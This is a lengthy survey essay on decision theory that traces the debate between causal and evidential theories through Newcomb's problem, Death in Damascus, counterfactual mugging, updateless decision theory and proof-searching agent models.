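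Lewis's definition of a dependency hypothesis contains two separate limits. The agent's preferences alone set the first, because a hypothesis has to cover whatever she cares about. She can care about the act itself, which is included in the value U(K and A), so someone who hates to look greedy can count that against taking both boxes. She may even care about evidence for its own sake. If she wants to spend the evening believing that she is rich, taking one box does cause something she wants. The second limit is that the dependence must be causal, which excludes the link between choice and prediction however much money is at stake. This limit doesn't come from her preferences, since an agent who wants only money doesn't care whether she gets it through causation or correlation, so causal theorists need a separate argument for it.

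### Smokers, and the charge of rewarding irrationality

Causal decision theorists usually argue by analogy. Skyrms (1980) imagined a world in which smoking is harmless but an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and, usually, lung cancer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. People with the lesion get cancer 99% of the time and people without it 1% of the time. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, the expected values calculated from conditional probabilities are $11,000 for smoking and $990,000 for abstaining, the same as for taking two boxes and one box in Newcomb's problem. Yet abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer. Lewis called this kind of reasoning "an irrational policy of managing the news", a phrase that *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) quotes with approval.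 Causal theorists say that if it is silly to give up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news, it is equally silly to give up the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem.

One-boxers point out that they leave with the million and two-boxers don't. The standard reply, which Yudkowsky and Soares trace to James Joyce's 1999 book, is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Two-boxers do worse because the predictor put less money in their boxes, and each of them still took all the money available. Sobel maintained that the argument holds even if the predictor is perfect, because the one-boxer would still have had another $1,000 if she had taken both boxes. Defenders of this reply can also accept that, before the prediction, a rational person has good reason to turn herself into a one-boxer, since her disposition will cause the predictor to put the million in the box. On this view, acquiring the disposition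 is rational even though the act it later produces is not.

This reply is consistent, but it can't settle the dispute, because it assumes that one-boxing is irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Newcomb's predictor with one who rewards people for picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet. That test would be unfair because it rewards people for following a particular rule, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice, however one arrives at it. (Later work formally defined this idea of a fair problem.) Yudkowsky and Soares also find a flaw in the analogy with smoking. A follower of CDT would pay to bind herself to one box before the prediction, but she would never pay to bind herself not to smoke. So even under CDT, a predictor differs from a lesion, at least before the prediction. A causal theorist can accept the difference and explain it by timing, since an early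 commitment causes the prediction and a late choice doesn't. Under FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares's own theory, the difference still matters after the prediction.

### Knowing one's own motives

Some evidential theorists tried to accept the causal verdicts without the talk of causes. Ellery Eells argued in 1981 and 1982 that an agent who knows herself well enough will find that the troublesome correlation has disappeared. The lesion makes people smoke by making them want to. If she already feels the craving, which philosophers came to call the "tickle", she has all the bad news that smoking could give her. In symbols, if C is the cause, S is a sign of it and E is a further effect, then

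P(E | C and S) = P(E | C)

and knowledge of C "screens off" the sign from the effect. Her chance of cancer given the craving is the same whether or not she smokes, so EDT also recommends smoking. In Newcomb's problem the common cause is the set of beliefs and desires that produces the choice and that the predictor went by. Suppose that, knowing her motives, she gives the million a probability of t whichever act she performs. EDT then values one box at 1,000,000t and two at 1,000,000t + 1,000.

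Facts about the agent's own mind are useful here only as evidence. The defence's weakness is that it requires a lot of self-knowledge. Lewis objected that a theory of choice should also cover agents who don't know their own desires or don't act on them. Paul Horwich added that a woman might know exactly what she wants and believes and still be unsure how these lead to her choice. For example, she might doubt that she maximises expected utility, and then she would learn something new from her choice.

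Eells answered in 1984 with a version in which the agent learns about herself by deliberating. As *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) describes it, she notices which way she is leaning, treats that as evidence, recalculates, and repeats this until nothing changes. Eells thought that by then she would treat any state she believed to be causally independent of her act as probabilistically independent of it too. Sobel doubted that this always happens. He also objected that even when EDT reaches the right act this way, it does so for the wrong reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon Huttegger, who developed the approach further in 2023, accepts that EDT and CDT can still disagree when the predictor knows more than the agent about how she decides.

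Soares and Levinstein describe a case in which introspection would not remove the correlation between act and outcome. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A reliable and honest predictor writes to tell her that he has sent the letter because exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and she won't pay. According to EDT, she should pay, because paying would be excellent evidence that there are no termites. The correlation comes from the predictor's rule for sending letters, and what the letter says is true whatever she knows about her motives, so no tickle screens it off.

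Jeffrey tried another repair in the second edition of his book, in 1983. He called a decision ratifiable if the act it selects has the highest expected value by the probabilities the agent would have once she had finally decided on it. The idea depends on a gap between deciding and acting, in which she could still do something else. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% predictor, the values are as follows:

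| Final decision | Value of then taking one box | Value of then taking two |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 990,000 | 991,000 |
| Two boxes | 10,000 | 11,000 |

Ordinary EDT compares the top left figure with the bottom right one, while Jeffrey's test compares figures within a row. A woman who has decided to take one box will see that she would do better by taking both, so her decision isn't ratifiable. A decision to take both boxes is ratifiable.

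The table assumes that the predictor foresees decisions but not last-minute slips. If he foresees the slips too, taking the second box after deciding on one is evidence that the million is missing, and taking both boxes no longer comes out $1,000 ahead. Jeffrey conceded in 2004 that ratification doesn't make the two theories agree in every case. Joyce thinks that even when it does, the reason for caring about it is causal. It is hard to see why an agent should evaluate her act while holding fixed the evidence her decision gives her, unless she already thinks the act can't change the facts which that evidence is about.

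### Death in Damascus

Ratifiability proved more useful to causal theorists, who had their own problem. Gibbard and Harper took this problem from a story about a man in Damascus who has an appointment with Death. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, and he will escape if he is not at the appointed place at the appointed hour. Death predicts people's movements very well and fixed the place in advance. Whichever city the man decides on, his decision is evidence that Death will be there, so he would do better to choose the other.

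In Newcomb's problem the value of q made no difference to CDT's verdict. Here it makes all the difference. In Soares and Levinstein's version, the traveller values her life at $1,000, the journey costs $1, and Death is a perfect predictor. If s is her credence that she will stay, it is also her credence that Death will be in Damascus, so

EU(stay) = 1,000 × (1 − s)

EU(flee) = 1,000 × s − 1

If she begins 90% confident that she will stay, staying is worth 100 and fleeing is worth 899. Since fleeing looks much better, she should become more confident that she will flee, and therefore that Death is in Aleppo. On Joyce's account, which builds on Skyrms's work on deliberation, she keeps revising her credences until they stop changing. This happens at s = 0.5005, where staying and fleeing are each worth 499.5.

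It is less clear what she should then do. Joyce says that she may do either, or toss a coin with any bias she likes. Frank Arntzenius thinks that CDT determines what she should believe about her act and nothing further. Other causal theorists had noticed in the 1980s that tossing a coin is ratifiable if Death can't foresee how it will land. This solves the problem for somebody who has such a coin, but if Death can foresee the toss, she dies in whichever city it sends her to. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986) argues instead that an option may be rational without being ratifiable, if the alternative that looks better once she has chosen that option isn't ratifiable either.

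Andy Egan published a related objection in 2007. An assassin is deciding whether to shoot, and knows that people who do so usually have a brain lesion that spoils their aim. Before deciding, he thinks he probably doesn't have the lesion, so by a simple version of CDT he should shoot. But shooting would be strong evidence that he will miss. Causal theorists who require ratifiability can take this into account, since they judge shooting by what he would believe if he did it. They still lack an agreed rule for cases in which no option is ratifiable, or several are. Anna Kusser and Wolfgang Spohn showed in 1992 that this instability can come from desires as well as beliefs, when choosing an option changes how much the agent wants its results.

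### May a deliberating agent predict herself?

The traveller's 0.5005 is a credence about her own act, formed while she is still deciding. Spohn argued in 1977 that decision theory has no place for such credences, and Isaac Levi came to agree, under the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. If they are right, the solution by steady credences fails. EDT then has an even worse problem, because it uses the conditional probability P(S | A), which is defined as P(S and A) divided by P(A), the probability that the agent performs the act. Levi criticised both EDT and CDT on this ground, but Joyce pointed out in reply that CDT's basic formula can do without P(A).

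Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, distinguishes two theses. The weak one is that a deliberating agent must regard each of her options as a serious possibility. The strong one is that she should not assign probabilities to her options at all. He uses a bet to argue from the first to the second. Suppose she can do *a* or *b* and prefers *a*, and someone offers her a bet that pays *S* if she does *a*. She now has four options, because she can combine either act with taking or refusing the bet. At any price below *S*, her best option is to take the bet and do *a*, which gives her the act she prefers and a profit. So she should be willing to pay any price up to *S*. If the fair price of a bet measures her credence, she is certain that she will do *a*. But then *b* is not a serious possibility, and by the weak thesis it was never one of her options. The same reasoning would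 remove every option except the best ones from every decision, so a theory of rational choice would have nothing left to rule out.

Wlodek Rabinowicz objected in 2002 that an agent's willingness to bet on *a* while doing *a* shows nothing about how she would bet on *a* considered by itself. Levi replies that someone who controls whether *a* happens can't consider the bet by itself. If she lacks that control, she can bet on *a* as she would on the weather, but then she isn't deliberating about whether to do *a*.

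Joyce denies that bets can measure an agent's credences about her own acts. A bet on one's own act gives one a new reason to perform it, so the bet may alter the probability it is supposed to measure. This seems the right answer to the betting argument, and Levi accepts that his conclusion depends on equating credences with betting rates. He also accepts that it isn't incoherent to have credences about one's options, but he and Spohn maintain that such credences are of no use in deliberation. Death in Damascus appears to be a counterexample to that claim. The traveller needs to estimate where Death will be, and with a perfect predictor that estimate can't differ from her estimate of where she will be herself.

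Hájek makes a similar point about more ordinary cases in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). A man choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq knows that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If deliberators can have no credences about their own choices, he can have none that she will be worried, and a player in the twin prisoner's dilemma can have none about what her twin will do. Hájek also describes a diner who thinks in the afternoon that he is about as likely as not to order the red wine. On the same view, this credence vanishes when he starts to deliberate at seven and reappears once he has ordered, although neither change is a response to evidence. Even while deliberating, he can surely judge that he is likelier to order red wine than a shot of petrol.

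Other arguments for the Spohn and Levi view appeal to freedom. According to these arguments, if I am free to do either thing, it is up to me which I do, and estimating what I will do gives up the point of view from which I choose. Hájek replies that this proves too much, since onlookers can assign probabilities to my choices without denying that I am free, and I can do the same for my own choice of dinner next Tuesday.

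Joyce thinks freedom supports the opposite conclusion. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007) he answers Jeffrey's doubt that anyone who believed in such strong correlations could see herself as choosing freely. He argues that an agent's belief about what she is about to do is so closely tied to the causes of her doing it that the belief creates evidence for itself. If she makes up her mind to take both boxes, she has excellent grounds for believing that she will, whatever her record suggests. So a free agent "need not proportion her beliefs about her own acts to the antecedent evidence", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. This gives Levi part of what he wanted, since she no longer has to predict her choice from evidence about her past habits. Vavova, in a reply to Hájek, states the disputed thesis in these terms, as a claim about whether it is rational to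 take evidence of one's likely act into account while deliberating. Someone could reject that evidence and still have a credence about what she will do, based on her present intentions.

Evidence from a person's past leaves some doubt about what they will do, so Joyce's agent can overrule it. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, suggests that prediction may have limits even when the predictor has a complete description of a deterministic agent, which seems to leave no doubt. Askell considers an agent who defies any prediction he is shown. Nothing about him is random, and a predictor who keeps her forecast to herself can be right about him every time, but no forecast he reads before acting can be correct. A program that reads its own code and tries to work out what it will do has the same problem if it is built to do the opposite of whatever it concludes. This difficulty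 returned when theorists began to design agents that prove things about their own actions.

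## From 2009: choosing for situations that did not occur

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees a choice that the agent goes on to make. In a case that appeared in 2009, the money depends instead on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. The case came from LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had started that February, according to the online *Timeline of decision theory*. Much of the argument about it also took place there, in posts and comments rather than journals.

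### Counterfactual mugging

A perfectly honest being called Omega appears and tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. Omega can work out what you would do in situations that haven't happened. You will never see Omega again.

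The case is due to Vladimir Nesov, in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), who first values the two possible policies from a point before the toss:

Pay on tails: 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

Refuse on tails: 0

Once the coin has landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth nothing. If you had heard about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused, and it would have been worth signing. Nesov rules this out by having you learn of the game only after the coin has landed.

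CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay. They already know that the coin landed tails, so unlike taking one box in Newcomb's problem, paying isn't evidence of anything good.

One commenter defended paying by imagining the other result. Suppose the coin had landed heads and Omega had told you that it would have given you $10,000, except that its simulation of you refused to pay on tails. You would wish you were the sort of person who pays, and anyone who wants to be that sort of person had better pay. Another commenter answered that the two results are no longer equally likely, and that handing over $100 now does nothing to get you the $10,000. The causal theorists' distinction between a disposition worth having and an act worth doing applies here. The first commenter has shown that the disposition to pay is worth having, which the second can accept.

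### Preferences over programs

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai, another contributor to the site, combined ideas from its discussions with some of his own to propose a theory on which the act is rational too. Yudkowsky was then working on timeless decision theory (TDT), the view that one should choose as if determining the output of the computation one runs, but he had not published it.

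He asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm, S. It has its own source code and an input X, which contains all its memories and sense data, and it must return an output Y. Its preferences concern how certain programs run. Each program P₁, P₂ and so on is a candidate for what the universe is, and some of them call S as a subroutine, which means that they run S whenever they need its answer. An execution history Eᵢ is a full record of how Pᵢ runs. For each possible output, S estimates how likely every combination of histories would be if it returned that output on input X. It then returns the Y with the highest

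EU(Y) = Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) × U(E₁, E₂, …)

Here U is the utility of the whole combination. Wei Dai left the estimating to a "mathematical intuition" module and admitted that nobody knew how to build one.

The theory later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). An ordinary agent that sees tails lowers the probability of heads to zero. S leaves every program's weight unchanged and uses X only to find where its answer makes a difference.

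In the mugging there are two programs to consider, and the AI starts each of them with $100. The tails program runs S on the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if S answers "pay". The heads program never gives S that input in the ordinary way. But it contains Omega, which predicts what S would answer to "tails" and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "pay". The agent's algorithm therefore affects both programs, and its answer to a single input helps determine how each of them runs. No signal passes between the branches, any more than one passes between two calculators that multiply the same numbers. (Nesov later called control of this kind ambient control.)

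If Omega predicts perfectly, an algorithm that pays ends with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. One that refuses keeps its $100 either way. The difference is $4,950, as in Nesov's calculation. Paying is still better when Omega is imperfect, as long as answering "pay" raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

UDT does not update on evidence, but it often behaves just like an agent that does. In Wei Dai's example, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones. The AI sees the balls drawn one at a time and, before each draw, must state the probability that the next ball is red. A standard scoring rule rewards accuracy. S considers all the possible orders at once and looks for the best reply to each history. After one red ball, the best reply is 4/9, because red comes next in four ninths of the orders that begin with red.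 Bayesian updating gives the same number. The two methods differ only when a reply to one history affects what happens in worlds with a different history.

### One answer at a time, or a whole policy

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Wei Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, doesn't choose one. It chooses a single action for the observation it has, by its prior p. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write this as

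π*(o) = the action a that maximises Eₚ(u | π*(o) = a)

where o is the observation, u is utility and π* is the policy the agent actually follows. As LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains, this is what remains of EDT's rule if we condition on the action but drop the observations.

An agent that chooses each answer separately can earn less than it could have. Suppose it must press a red or a green button, after which someone erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and has it choose again. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each, and it knows these terms throughout. If it assigns probability g to choosing green in the other round, pressing green has an expected value of 10g dollars and pressing red has an expected value of 5(1 − g) dollars. It therefore presses red whenever g is less than a third, and if it does so in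 both rounds, it gets $5 instead of $10.

In 2010 Wei Dai corrected this in UDT 1.1, which compares whole policies:

π* = the policy π that maximises Eₚ(u | π* = π)

This version compares green-green with red-red directly and takes the $10. Soares and Fallenstein call the general idea "policy selection" and count it as one of two recent insights into decision theory.

The main attraction of UDT 1.1 is that an agent that already chooses the best policy does not need contracts or commitments. Demski and colleagues proved a formal version of this claim for an agent that can modify itself and whose payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it, and therefore has the same payoff. So UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. CDT lacks this property, because a causal agent that expects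 to meet Newcomb's predictor would prefer to turn itself into a one-boxer.

The proof is short because the assumption already contains most of the conclusion, and Demski and colleagues find it unsatisfying. An agent that settles everything in one enormous calculation never has to trust a later self whose reasoning it can't foresee. UDT 1.0 does leave decisions for later, but their first theorem about it has to assume that problems like the one with the buttons don't arise.

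### Must the payer care about the other branch?

Suppose the agent gives weight w to the heads branch and 1 − w to the tails branch. Paying is better when

10,000w > 100(1 − w), which means w > 100/10,100, or about 1 percent.

An agent that has updated on tails gives heads a weight w of zero, so it refuses to pay. UDT keeps w at 0.5 and pays, and at these stakes it would still pay if w were only 0.01.

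The meaning of the weight is less clear once everyone knows that the coin landed tails. One possible answer is that, under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the heads branch may really exist and contain someone who gets the money. Nesov rules this answer out in a postscript by stipulating that the coin lands the same way in almost every quantum branch and that you don't care about the rest.

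In UDT's formalism, the agent pays because its utility function takes the history of the heads program as an input. If we removed that input, the agent would keep its $100. Demski and colleagues suggest thinking of UDT as maximising welfare over all of one's possible selves, and on this reading the agent pays out of generosity to someone who might have existed.

The rival reading is that an agent can have good reason to pay without such generosity, because paying is a profitable policy. A variant called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma supports this reading. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives you $10,000 if it predicted that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 whether the coin lands heads or tails. An agent that ignores the other branch refuses to pay and gets nothing either way. So even someone who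 cares only about the actual world should want to be an agent that always pays.

An agent that would otherwise refuse might find a reason to pay if it notices that it reasons identically in both branches. If it pays now, it would have paid in the other branch too, so it could pay to get money in its own world. This inference is weaker if Omega asks for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, since an agent willing to pay the smaller sum may not be willing to pay the larger. Yet an agent that always pays still gains at least $9,800.

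This variant is good evidence that choosing by policy can benefit an agent with no interest in unreal worlds. But it can't settle Nesov's original case, in which the person who pays is simply $100 poorer in the only world there is. To pay there, she must either give the heads branch some weight for its own sake or defer to a valuation she would have made earlier. (Neither is the same as wanting it to be true, in the actual world, that things might have gone differently. Philosophers developed a separate theory of such preferences.)

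UDT can't easily represent someone who refuses for the usual reason, which is that she wants money in whichever branch turns out to be actual. On tails she wants to keep her $100, and on heads she wants the $10,000. No fixed w captures this, because a w low enough to justify refusing on tails would mean that she hardly cared about getting $10,000 on heads. Her preference is indexical, meaning it refers to her own position, as "here" and "me" do. Wei Dai (2023) puts indexical values first in a list of seven open problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. His utility function takes complete histories as input and has no way to specify which person is "me". Agents with indexical values would want to change themselves, but humans seem to have such values anyway.

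This is a limit on preference, and an odd one for a theory that lets an agent care about the running of any program. As with Savage's framework, the theory excludes the preference because it can't express it.

### Probability as a degree of caring

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the two probabilities of one half in Nesov's calculation come from. You hear about the toss and its result together, so you never knew about this coin without also knowing how it had landed. The probabilities come from a prior that somebody has to construct for the problem.

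Later in 2009 Wei Dai asked the same thing about probabilities in general. His *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* treats them as weights on possible worlds and considers four accounts of what the weights measure. They might be an agent's beliefs about which single world is real. If every world is real, they might be beliefs about which one the agent is in. If reality comes in degrees, they might measure how real each world is. Or all possible worlds might be real, and the weights might measure how much the agent cares about each.

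The first three accounts share the difficulty that a prior should represent complete ignorance, but any particular prior contains information. Solomonoff's prior, a popular candidate, treats the world as the output of a computer program and favours shorter programs. But a program's length depends on the machine it is written for, and complete ignorance gives no reason to choose one machine over another. *Probabilities are not the right concept* adds that such a prior assigns zero probability to worlds that no program could produce. If a trustworthy alien civilisation claimed to own a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, which no ordinary computer can do, we would have to be certain the claim was false.

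Wei Dai leaned towards the fourth account because it tolerates arbitrariness best, since nobody demands proof that one's values are correct. The account also fits the mathematics, in which a weight affects a decision only through its product with a utility. An agent that gives heads and tails equal weight and values a dollar equally in both will choose exactly as one that gives heads a weight of 0.1 and tails 0.9 but values a dollar nine times as much in heads. Some philosophers of physics have made a similar proposal about quantum branches, though they start from a theory in which all the branches exist.

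A commenter objected that this makes the difference between a creationist and a scientist one of taste, and asked why you shouldn't give all the weight to possible worlds where everything works out as you would like, and stop worrying. Wei Dai replied that rationality doesn't select the initial weights, but that some decisions are still better than others given what you care about. As a test, he asked whether you would put your savings into lottery tickets if someone convinced you that all possible worlds are real and that you only had to decide which to care about. If you wouldn't, you already care more about simple, orderly worlds than about convenient ones.

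The test is a good reply to the suspicion that everybody secretly has a wishful prior, and the commenter conceded that he would have to think about it. But it doesn't show that a person who really has one is mistaken. On Wei Dai's account, we can only call her unusual, which seems a serious drawback to anyone who thinks the creationist has got something wrong.

This account greatly strengthens the claim that preference is the only limit. It turns the disagreement over w into one about what to care about, so the payer and the refuser may each be right given their own preferences. But preference doesn't settle dependence, because whether the heads program pays out when S answers "pay" is a fact about that program, however much anyone cares about it.

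### A digit of pi

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaced the coin with a digit of pi. Omega reports that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would have paid on an even digit. Unlike the coin landing heads, this digit being odd is logically impossible.

Nesov wanted to undermine the intuition that this makes a difference. He considers the next digit, 5. Because it is odd, Omega has to work out what you would have done had it been even. If Omega just runs your program, the program will calculate the digit and find that it is odd. An agent that pays only on odd digits would then pay in the simulation and collect the $10,000, although it would refuse whenever Omega really asked. So Nesov's Omega edits the program first. It finds the step that works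 out whether the digit is odd, replaces the result with "false", and runs the edited code. That agent now refuses to pay in the simulation and gets nothing.

The weak point is how Omega would edit the program. The calculation of one remote digit may sit in one place, but it is unclear what Omega would have to change to make the number 1 even. Nesov thought this case was harder but not different in kind. A commenter replied that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if a false piece of arithmetic were true, because the answer depends on how Omega chooses to edit. An agent that knew Omega's method would want to rewrite its own code to suit it, and no algorithm could be stable under every such method. The objection does not apply if Omega asks only what the agent would do if *told* that the digit is even, because running a program on a given input has a definite result.

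That helps only when the agent relies on Omega's report of the digit. A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) points out that if you check the digit yourself, there is no fact about what you would have done after correctly verifying a falsehood. One could instead ask what you would do if your checking had malfunctioned. Wei Dai had used this possibility in the discussion of Nesov's post. If Omega predicts by running edited copies of the agent, an agent whose check comes out "even" can't tell whether the digit is even or the agent is itself a copy that Omega has tampered with. It might then pay because its answer could be the one that earns the $10,000. This reason for paying doesn't require caring about impossible worlds, but it applies only as long as the agent can doubt its own arithmetic.

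The main argument of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* concerns an AI that can't calculate the millionth digit of pi and thinks odd and even equally likely. It must write a program to face Omega on its behalf, with all the computing power the program needs, and decide whether the program should pay if asked. Choosing to pay is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI accepts, so the program will hand over the money even when the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. If the AI wants this of a program, it seems that to be consistent it must also pay once it can calculate the digit itself, which would mean keeping its original "logical prior" forever.

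*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) contrasts a "stupid" agent, which can't compute the digit and should agree to pay, with a "smart" one, which can. But the same agent may be stupid at first and smart later. If it reasons at length before fixing its policy, it has already updated on mathematics. If it fixes the policy at once, it relies on its poor initial beliefs about mathematics. *Doubts about Updatelessness* reports a growing suspicion, prompted by the pi version, that complete updatelessness may not be achievable.

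### Which prior?

Doubts about the prior also arise with ordinary coins. A commenter on Nesov's first post proposed No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth 10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33 percent. An agent that never updates must keep acting on its original p even after Omega turns up, although common sense suggests that No-mega no longer matters by then.

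Abram Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, describes a similar trap. An agent's prior gives it an even chance of ending up on Earth or in Lizard World, where lizards reward agents whose policy is to update. If the reward is worth more than the expected gain from paying Omega, the agent will refuse to pay on Earth, even when there are plainly no lizards. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, but a broad prior includes many possibilities like Lizard World, and UDT lets each of them influence the agent's policy.

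In a repeated version of the problem, Omega comes back every week to ask for payment, always citing the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 each week, provided you would have paid each week on tails. The calculation is the same every week, so an agent using UDT pays every time, for ever. Demski expects many readers who would pay in the first week to feel foolish by the hundredth, and even more foolish if Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

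One way out is to let the agent change its prior. In the original idea of open-minded updatelessness, the agent could do this when it became aware of a possibility it had never considered, or when it thought harder about how to choose a prior. Demski also considers a more drastic rule, Eventual Learning, under which the agent acts updatelessly for a time but eventually takes every observation into account. Such an agent will stop paying for the old coin, but Demski still wants it to learn to pay if Omega tosses a new coin each week, because those tosses are part of what the world is like.

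Another suggestion is that the branches should bargain. Imagine that Omega will come five times and that you have $500. In Nash's theory of bargaining, the parties settle on the deal that maximises the product of their gains. If each branch would have nothing without a deal, the figures are these:

| Times you pay | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
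| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

UDT with even weights would have the agent pay all five times, while under the bargain it pays only twice. Demski offers this as a toy example. In a single mugging, the agent in the tails branch gives up $100 and gets nothing back, so it has no reason to bargain unless it can share in some wider agreement.

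A defender of UDT will say that all these proposals ask the agent to ignore good reasons. By the agent's own prior, the lizards were a serious possibility, and an agent that plans to stop using its prior has a motive to rewrite itself so that it keeps using it. Demski answered in 2024 that nobody had proved that UDT avoids self-modification. The 2025 theorem partly fills that gap, but it uses the prior p to evaluate every policy, so it can't reassure an agent that suspects p is wrong.

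Demski's better argument concerns an AI whose designers know exactly what humans value but have two candidates for the human prior and can't tell which is correct. Acting on an even mixture of the two would be catastrophic as judged by the correct prior. The AI is clever enough to find out which prior is correct, and the designers would surely want it to do so and act on the answer. He thinks people are in the same position about their own priors.

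One reply to his essay recommends that an agent stick to its prior about physics but learn about logic from experience. The agent would then pay when a coin flip decides the outcome, and eventually stop paying when a digit of pi decides it. Its author admits that the proof is still to come.

These proposals fit badly with the idea that a prior is only a record of what one cares about. If it were, Demski's AI could discover a correct prior only by learning what its designers care about. Demski accepts that his view needs a standard for priors that goes beyond accuracy. Wei Dai also seems less comfortable with arbitrariness than he was in 2009. In the discussion of his 2023 post, he told the developer of a newer theory that he would find it unsatisfying if the choice of its prior were subjective or arbitrary. The developer replied that the prior clearly is subjective, since agents tend to do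 well in the worlds their own prior favours and no prior is best in every world.

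## From 2010: deriving how the world depends on the agent's program

In August 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who contributed to LessWrong, showed that in simple cases a plain search for proofs could serve as Wei Dai's unbuilt "mathematical intuition" module. He admitted that the agent in his *What a reduction of “could” could look like* was completely impractical. But it knows its own code perfectly and can still compare alternatives, a combination that had seemed hard to achieve.

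### An agent that searches for proofs

In Slepnev's model, the world is a program, world(), which takes no input and returns a number, the utility. The agent is another program without inputs, agent(), which returns a number that stands for an action. world() runs agent(), and agent() can read the source code of both. Because everything is deterministic, the agent can be uncertain only about what follows from the code. Its task is to make world() return as high a number as possible.

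If 1 stands for taking one box and 2 for taking both, Newcomb's problem looks like this:

```
world():
    opaque = 1,000,000 if agent() = 1, otherwise 0
    if agent() = 1: return opaque
    if agent() = 2: return opaque + 1,000
```

The agent goes through every proof up to some maximum length in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It writes down each theorem of the form

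if agent() = a, then world() = u

and when the search ends, it returns the a that goes with the largest u. Two such theorems are easy to prove just by reading world(). If agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000, and if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000. So the agent takes one box.

The second theorem has a false condition, because the agent doesn't return 2. In logic, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so any such statement with a false condition is true. "If agent() = 2, then world() = 5,000,000" is therefore also true, but Slepnev argues that it can't mislead the agent, because the agent can't prove it. If the agent could prove it, it would return 2 to get the five million, which would make the condition true. But world() returns 1,000 when the agent returns 2, so the agent would have proved a falsehood in Peano arithmetic. The agent always makes the condition of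 the theorem it acts on true, so it gets the amount stated in the theorem.

A commenter asked why the agent can't follow this argument itself, conclude that it will take one box, and so prove that agent() is not 2. The argument assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The agent therefore can't use the argument to learn what it will choose.

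Another comment showed why the agent needs proofs rather than merely true statements. Suppose world() returns 1,000 if the agent takes action 1 and 5 if it takes action 2. The agent relies on a module that assigns probability close to 1 to two statements: if the agent takes action 1, world() returns 1, and if it takes action 2, world() returns 5. The agent therefore takes action 2. Both statements are now true, the first only because the agent didn't take action 1. An adviser can therefore lead an agent to the worse option by telling it only true statements about its options.

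### When the predictor is a different program

For the version of Newcomb's problem above, there is a simpler method. We could replace every call to agent() with 1 and run the result, then do the same with 2, and compare. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, changed one line to show what this method misses:

```
world2():
    opaque = 1,000,000 if agent2() = 1, otherwise 0
    if agent() = 1: return opaque
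    if agent() = 2: return opaque + 1,000
```

Here agent2() is the predictor. It always returns the same number as agent() but may be a different program. Replacing agent() with 1 and then with 2 does not change agent2(), so taking both boxes yields 1,000 more than taking one, as in the causal theorist's calculation.

An agent that searches for proofs can discover that an outcome depends on its decision even where its own name doesn't appear. If it can prove that agent2() and agent() return the same number, it can prove that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000, just as before.

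Nesov's third version gives world3() an explicit slot for the agent's action, while the prediction still comes from agent2(). The slot can make it seem that the result depends on the agent only there, so Nesov recommends removing it by substituting agent() into it and letting the agent work out every dependence itself. A decision problem then consists of definitions of the agent and the world, and finding how the world depends on the agent is part of the solution.

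This is a different way of handling the issue that divided causal and evidential theorists. Gibbard and Harper had to exclude backtracking conditionals, and Lewis built causation into his dependency hypotheses. Nesov does neither, but he assumes that an agent controls whatever follows logically from a statement about its action. A causal theorist can reply that a proof linking one-boxing to the million establishes only a correlation, even if that correlation is certain.

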